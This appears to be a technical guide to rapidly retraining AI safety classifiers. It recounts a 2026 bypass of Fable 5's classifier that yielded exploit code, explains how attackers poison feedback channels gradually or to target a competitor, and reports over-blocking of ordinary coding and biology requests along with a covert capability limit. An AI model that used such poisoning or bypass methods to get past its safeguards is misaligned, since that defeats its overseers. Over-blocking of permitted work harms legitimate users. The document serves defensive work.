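In an emergency, the silent run is therefore the easiest step to drop. In the worked example, dropping it cuts the window from 14 days to 13 and prevents about 230 uses of the attack. If the false-positive rate has doubled, the first stage of the release reveals it but results in about 250 extra wrongful blocks.

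### Rolling back

A rollback sends traffic back to the previous version. It takes minutes if that version is still loaded on the servers, but it exposes the system again to the attack that prompted the update. The company should therefore keep any temporary filter running until the new version has been live for several days. If the new version over-blocks on only one subject, engineers can raise the threshold for that subject and leave the rest of the update in place.

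It helps to agree in advance on what triggers a rollback, such as any subject's block rate reaching twice what the earlier tests predicted. Without a rule like this, engineers may spend hours deciding whether a rise in complaints is serious.

### Fable 5 from launch to return

Anthropic had to update a classifier under unusual pressure in June 2026. The dates below come from the company's announcements and two news accounts, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

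| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US government about a bypass that Amazon's researchers have found in Fable 5. Amazon has also told Anthropic. |
| 12 June | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to act, then imposes export controls. Anthropic suspends both models that night. |
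| 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff arrive in Washington for talks. |
| 16 June | The talks end without agreement. |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. Anthropic announces a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. |

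The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Government officials treated it as a national security threat. One told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have come if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

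Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the safety margin was blocking as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked what a normal defender would ask.

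Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, which a government worried about an unusually capable model would want to know. However, a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company no details of the threat when they demanded the suspension. Anthropic also says the government's own testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would be surprising if the old ones had a serious weakness.

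### Where the 19 days went

Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many of those days it spent on retraining. If the June update was as quick as the one in the company's 2025 safeguards report, training and evaluation took only a few hours.

Negotiation seems to have taken much more time. Four days after the suspension, the talks had failed. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which retraining cannot provide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of joint work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. During the same period, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence, trained the classifier and had the government test it. These activities probably overlapped,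 so we can't work out how long each took by subtraction.

After the suspension closed the exposure window on 12 June, further delay gave attackers no more time to use the bypass, but it kept the model unavailable to every legitimate user. An operator in a similar position should record separate times for training, testing and outside approval, because faster training doesn't shorten outside approval.

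### The delay in correcting wrongful blocks

Users had complained about excessive blocking even before the stricter July classifier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Fixing over-blocking also involves a lag, from the first wrongful block until a corrected version is live. During that time, the company again has to notice the problem, label examples, retrain and test.

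Users can report wrongful blocks only if they recognise them. Anthropic said it would tell users when a request went to the weaker model. Even so, paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that people in July thought Fable 5 itself had got worse. An outside tester needed a day to show that the model hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks elsewhere.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that was hidden from users by design. It deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers found the policy in the model's documentation and protested, and that Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible within about a day. If nobody had read that part of the documentation, few users could have known there was a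 restriction to report.

The biology classifier took longer to correct. Anthropic announced the new version on 7 August, 59 days after launch, although Fable 5 was available for only about 40 of those days. The company spent several weeks rewriting the rules and asking inside and outside experts for comments. It then generated new data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. Anthropic had expected the over-blocking and accepted it because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

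The 85% reduction in biology-related fallbacks includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't measure the change in the false-positive rate. Anthropic didn't publish the change in missed attacks, so it's hard to judge how much the update weakened protection, if at all. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

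Anthropic released improved cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 62 days after Fable 5 returned. The new classifier blocks far fewer requests for secure coding, patching and incident response than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic measures the improvement against the classifier Fable 5 launched with. The July classifier was stricter about coding, so users who had stayed through the summer probably saw a larger change. Anthropic may also have refined the July classifier before September.

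Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets everybody look for flaws in source code and write inputs that demonstrate them. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the person asking is more likely to be an attacker. The newly allowed work appears close to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. If so, the emergency classifier blocked a kind of work over the summer that Anthropic later decided to allow.

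Some over-blocking remained. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, although the two are the same model and the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Other companies could measure over-blocking in the same way before a release by running an ordinary benchmark with the classifier on and off.

Loosening a classifier takes longer than tightening it. Engineers need examples of a technique to block it, but to allow more harmless requests, they have to decide where the new boundary lies and then show that attackers can't get through by imitating the newly allowed requests. Loosening is also less urgent once the attack no longer works. The public could have used the Amazon bypass for at most three days, but the response to it took Fable 5 offline for 19 days and then made coding help worse for up to two months.

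On the imagined service, an emergency classifier that doubles the false-positive rate to 0.2% wrongly blocks 10,000 more requests a day, or 620,000 in 62 days. Delaying release by two days to add harmless training examples might prevent most of these blocks, but in the worked example it would allow about 650 more uses of the attack. It is usually better to release the strict version immediately and start work on its replacement the same day. If the replacement goes live a week later, the extra wrongful blocks total 70,000. The replacement needs a fixed deadline.

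## Protecting the training data from poisoning

A company that retrains its classifier on new attacks is training it partly on text that attackers wrote. An attacker who realises this can try to influence the next version of the classifier as well as get past the current one. Poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the classifier learns something false. The attacker needs only a feedback channel, which is any route by which users, reporters or live traffic can influence the training data, and doesn't have to break into the company's computers. Developers of malware detectors have the same problem because they often collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks). *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that this gives attackers a way to supply poisoned samples.

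### Blocking too much or too little

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes availability attacks, in which the poisoning causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable, from integrity attacks, in which it makes the system miss harmful inputs. For a safety classifier, an availability attack mostly means blocking harmless requests. The attacker may target everybody's requests or only those that mention a certain subject or a competitor's product.

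Someone who wants harmful answers can benefit from both. If the classifier blocks too many harmless requests, the company may raise the threshold or switch the classifier off, which lets real attacks through.

The most direct effect of a false example depends on the label it is likely to get:

| Feedback channel | Usual label | Most direct effect of a false example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak reports | harmful | the classifier blocks similar harmless requests |
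| Appeals against wrongful blocks | harmless | the classifier misses similar attacks |
| Traffic that nobody reports within 30 days | harmless | the classifier misses similar attacks |

The last channel requires the least effort, because a disguised request that gets through without a complaint automatically becomes a "harmless" example. A company should still test examples from every channel for both kinds of error.

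### Poisoned spam filters

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free filter that scores a message by how often its words have appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. They assumed an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker could write any message text, but every attack message entered the training data labelled as spam. That label was correct, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack.

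One attack filled messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words so that a spam filter would learn to associate those words with spam. The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. A limit on the amount of text from one sender would have restricted this attack far more than a limit on the number of messages.

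Another attack tried to block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words that the email was likely to use. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target emails. Most other mail was unaffected, so the organisation would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

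Huang and colleagues explain that rare words were the easiest to poison because few unpoisoned messages offset the false association. The same probably applies to rare subjects and languages in a safety classifier's training data.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced spam groups tried to poison Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say how much they changed the filter.

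At an AI company, the closest equivalent to users' spam labels is appeals against wrongful blocks. People who run a spam filter for their own mail have little reason to mislabel it, but Huang and colleagues point out that many users of a webmail service may be malicious. An AI company faces the same problem as the webmail provider because its attackers are also its customers.

### Gradual poisoning across retraining rounds

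An attacker can also spread the poisoning over several retrainings so that no single change looks suspicious. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Antidote*, using a detector that learns normal traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. The attacker prepared to flood one route without causing an alarm by sending extra, irregular traffic along it while the detector was learning, so that large swings there came to look normal.

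*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the experiment. The data came from Abilene, a US research network with 144 routes between 12 sites. The researchers trained the detector on one week of traffic and simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute interval of the following week. With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. After poisoning raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who could see traffic across the whole network raised that to 38%, but few real attackers could see that much.

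In the gradual version of the attack, the attacker added a little more traffic each week. The researchers retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the current detector had flagged. This cleaning didn't stop the attack, because each increase was small enough for most of it to pass as normal. The retrained detector then accepted a slightly larger increase. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of the work, reports that increases of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of avoiding detection.

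A safety classifier that relies on self-training has the same weakness unless some labels come from people or from a fixed older version.

To defend against poisoning, the researchers fitted the detector using statistics based on medians, which a few extreme values can't move far. The new detector worked about as well as the original on clean data, and poisoning that badly damaged the original had only a slight effect on the new one. Engineers training a language model can still limit how much any one source contributes to training, although the model has no single average that they could replace with a median.

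### How much a limited share can achieve

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple detector. The detector treats the average of its stored examples as normal and flags any input more than a distance r from it. The attacker sends inputs just inside this limit, and each one pulls the average slightly towards the input the attacker wants the detector to accept.

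Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in units of r. If the detector starts with n examples and the attacker supplies the next i, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all its old data

D = i/n if each new example takes the place of an average old one

Keeping old data makes large shifts much harder:

| Shift the attacker wants | Examples needed if all old data stay | Examples needed with a fixed amount of data |
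|---|---|---|
| 1 × r | 1.7n | n |
| 2 × r | 6.4n | 2n |
| 3 × r | 19n | 3n |

The drawback of keeping everything is that the detector also adapts more slowly to honest changes.

These formulas assume that all new data comes from the attacker. If he supplies only a share ν and the detector stores a fixed amount of data, the expected shift has a ceiling however long he continues. Each of his examples pushes the centre outwards by an amount proportional to 1, while each honest example pulls it back by an amount proportional to D. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the most he can expect is

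D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by 0.053 of r, and one who controls 15% can shift it by 0.18 of r. Kloft and Laskov tested this on requests to a real web server and 20 kinds of attack on such servers. To succeed, the attacker needed between about 5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. For one kind, the formula predicted a minimum share of 15.2%, and the simulated poisoning succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

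A cap of 5% on any attacker's share would therefore have protected this detector against all 20. But the calculation assumes that honest traffic stays the same on average, and applies only to this kind of detector. Modern safety classifiers can fail at much lower shares. *Rapid Poison* found that poisoning about 1% of a rapid-response training set could produce false-positive rates of up to 100% on targeted inputs and false-negative rates of up to 96%. Screening in that study missed 10.3% of poisoned examples and flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Using a hardened model to generate the training examples cut false positives on one subject from 98% to 0%. However, the researchers warn that adaptive attackers may get past such defences.

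### Provenance, reputation and caps

Most defences depend on knowing where each training example came from. For every example, the company should store the supplier's account, the channel, the date and, if software generated the example, the original it was based on. Engineers can use these records to limit how much data they take from a suspicious source or to remove everything that came from it, although the records don't show whether an example is false.

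The company should apply any per-source cap after proliferation. Suppose a reporter sends five jailbreaks and the software writes 200 examples from each. The resulting 1,000 examples would make up 1% of a training set of 100,000, even though they came from only five reports. A cap of 0.1% per source would limit this reporter to 100 examples, or 20 from each report.

A cap on the whole training set can still leave one subject exposed. Suppose a set of about 100,000 examples includes 1,000 clean ones about biology. Adding 200 poisoned biology examples increases the total by only 0.2%, but a sixth of the biology examples are then poisoned. Separate caps for each subject and language would prevent this.

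An attacker can get around a per-account cap by using more accounts. Ten accounts at 0.1% each can still supply 1% of the data, so the company also needs a combined limit for all unverified reporters. An honest researcher who finds most of the new techniques will soon reach his limit too, but staff can check his reports by hand and exempt them.

Bursztein suggests giving less weight to each additional example from the same user. A company can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved accurate. Both measures make poisoning slower and more expensive, but a patient attacker can send honest reports first or buy an established account. Bursztein describes busy black markets for accounts. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible, since attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to hide their own involvement. If false reports lead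 the classifier to block requests about one company, its competitors are not necessarily to blame.

For important attacks, the company's testers can reproduce the technique in their own words and generate training examples from that version, which gives the reporter much less control over what enters the training data. This takes staff time, and the testers may fail to reproduce an attack or may copy a misleading feature of the original.

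### Screening out harmful examples

Nelson and colleagues proposed a screening method called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 separate test messages at random from existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
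4. Repeat this with five random draws and reject the new message if the average damage is large.

The researchers tested it on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 cases of the broad attack. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

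The method couldn't distinguish attack messages aimed at a single email from ordinary spam. The attack messages' effect appears only when the target email arrives, and the test messages may include nothing like it. The trial was also small, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary.

Testing examples one by one would be impractical for a large classifier. Sangfor's version takes about six hours to train, so testing each of the 2,740 examples for its gambling threat separately would take nearly two years on the same hardware. Engineers could instead leave out one source at a time, or screen with a much smaller classifier, but poison may not affect a small classifier in the same way as the large one. Screening can also reject clean examples if the test data is out of date, for instance after the company changes its rules.

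Nelson and colleagues also tried to defend the filter by choosing new thresholds after training. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all the spam was classed as "unsure" even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned. An AI company could have the same problem when it recalibrates. If poisoning raises the scores of harmless requests, engineers will raise the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and the damage will appear only as more missed attacks. They should therefore compare true-positive rates before and after training at the same false-positive rate.

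### Trusted tests and comparisons between versions

According to Bursztein, Google requires a classifier to give correct answers on a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content before any release. Such a test set protects against poisoning only if nothing in it comes from the feedback channel. Staff or trusted testers should write or check every example, and the company should keep the set secret so attackers can't design poisoned data that gets past it.

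A trusted test set can miss targeted damage. If a poisoned classifier blocks every harmless request that mentions a certain company, and one harmless request in 10,000 mentions it, a random test would hardly show the problem. The same is true of over-blocking on any rare subject. Separate tests for well-known companies would help, but the attacker can choose a name that nobody thought to test.

A silent run that compares the new version with the previous one is much better at finding this kind of damage. On the imagined service, about 1,000 requests a day mention the company, and the new version would block all of them. Total blocks would rise by only a tenth, from about 10,000 to 11,000, but engineers who group the two versions' disagreements by subject would find 1,000 that mention the company.

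The comparison is less useful for missed attacks. If poisoning has created a gap that the attacker hasn't used yet, ordinary traffic may not reveal it. The comparison also fails when poisoning is gradual. If wrongful blocks on one subject rise by 5% a week, no single weekly comparison looks alarming, but after 12 weeks they are 80% higher. Engineers should therefore also compare the new version with one from several months ago, or with a version trained only on trusted data. More of those differences will be real improvements, so reviewing them takes longer.

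### Quarantine and speed

A quarantine keeps new examples out of training while the company checks them. In that time, staff may find that several reporters are using linked accounts, that somebody else has reported the same technique, or that the supposed jailbreak doesn't work. Holding examples without checking them achieves little. Even a careful 3-day quarantine will miss an attacker who behaves normally for three days, or one who spreads the poisoning over several weeks.

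In the worked example, a 3-day quarantine between labelling and training lengthens the average exposure window by just over a fifth, from 14 days to 17. At the growth rate used earlier, total misuse roughly doubles, from about 1,060 to 2,160.

The company can avoid much of this delay. Examples from its own testers don't need the same quarantine as reports from outsiders. When an outside report arrives, the company can check the sender during the 3 days that labelling takes. If those checks are enough, the window stays at 14 days.

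Some checks need the final label. The company can still train and test a new version with the quarantined examples, as long as no users get that version before the checks are complete. Training takes half a day and the tests before the staged release take about 1.25 days. Because these 1.75 days now fall within the quarantine, the quarantine lengthens the window by 1.25 days on average instead of 3. If an example turns out to be poisoned, engineers have to discard the new version and take another 1.75 days to train and test a replacement without that example.

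A temporary pattern filter can also make the wait safer. The table assumes that a filter goes live on day 6 and blocks a fixed share of successful uses from then on:

| Share blocked by the filter | Total uses without quarantine | Total uses with a 3-day quarantine | Additional uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,060 | 2,160 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 590 | 1,140 | 550 |
| 90% | 220 | 330 | 110 |
| 100% | 130 | 130 | 0 |

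If the filter stops nearly every attempt and blocks few harmless requests, retraining can wait until the full quarantine ends. If people start to reword the attack and the filter stops only half of the attempts, waiting lets too many attacks through, and the company should retrain early on examples written by its own testers. For an attack where one answer could cause serious damage, even 110 additional uses may be unacceptable, and withdrawing the affected feature is safer than relying on the filter.

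An attacker can also trick a company into writing a bad filter. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on Autograph, a system that automatically wrote blocking rules from the traffic of computers it considered infected. The attacker made a computer look infected and then sent traffic resembling that of legitimate users, so Autograph wrote rules that blocked those users. But a person can read a short text pattern and test it on stored traffic in a few hours. This is much harder to do with a retrained classifier, so it is reasonable to release a filter before the quarantine ends.

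### Removing poison and choosing a cadence

Rolling back the classifier to an earlier version stops the immediate harm from poisoning, but the harm will return with the next training run if the false examples are still in the data. The company has to remove them, along with any examples that proliferation generated from them. If it uses self-training, it should also discard or recheck the labels that the poisoned versions assigned.

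Deleting poisoned data doesn't undo its effect on a classifier that has already learned from it. *Rapid Poison* cites research in which weaknesses created by poisoning survived later rounds of retraining. It is safer to restart from the base model, as Sangfor does, or from a version that predates the first suspicious example.

A long rollback also removes protection against recent attacks. If the company finds poison that entered six weeks ago and has been fixing threats at Sangfor's rate, the last clean version lacks about ten fixes. Raising the blocking threshold for a subject the classifier wrongly blocks, or adding a temporary filter for attacks it misses, may let the current version stay live while engineers train a clean one. The new training data can still contain poison from accounts that nobody has connected to the attacker, so the new version has to pass the tests that revealed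 the problem.

Frequent retraining makes both poisoning and recovery faster. A false example that passes every check starts to affect the live classifier an average of 6 days after it is labeled with weekly runs, and 3 days after with daily runs. Removing it through the regular schedule takes just as long, so if the company notices the problem 20 days after the release, the example affects the live classifier for 26 days under weekly retraining and 23 under daily. An emergency run would cut the removal time to about 2.5 days under either schedule.

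More frequent retraining can also help a gradual attacker, because each version that accepts a little more poison makes it easier for the next to accept more. The network detector's three weekly increases might take only three days with daily retraining, if the attacker could supply the same share of each day's data. Training only on recent data eventually removes old poison, provided each version starts from a clean base model, but it also gives each new example more weight.

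A company can reduce this risk by using different schedules for different sources. It might train every day on examples from its own testers and admit outside reports once a week, after quarantine. Attacks that its testers can reproduce then have an average window of 11 days, and only attacks that depend on outside examples have the full 17.
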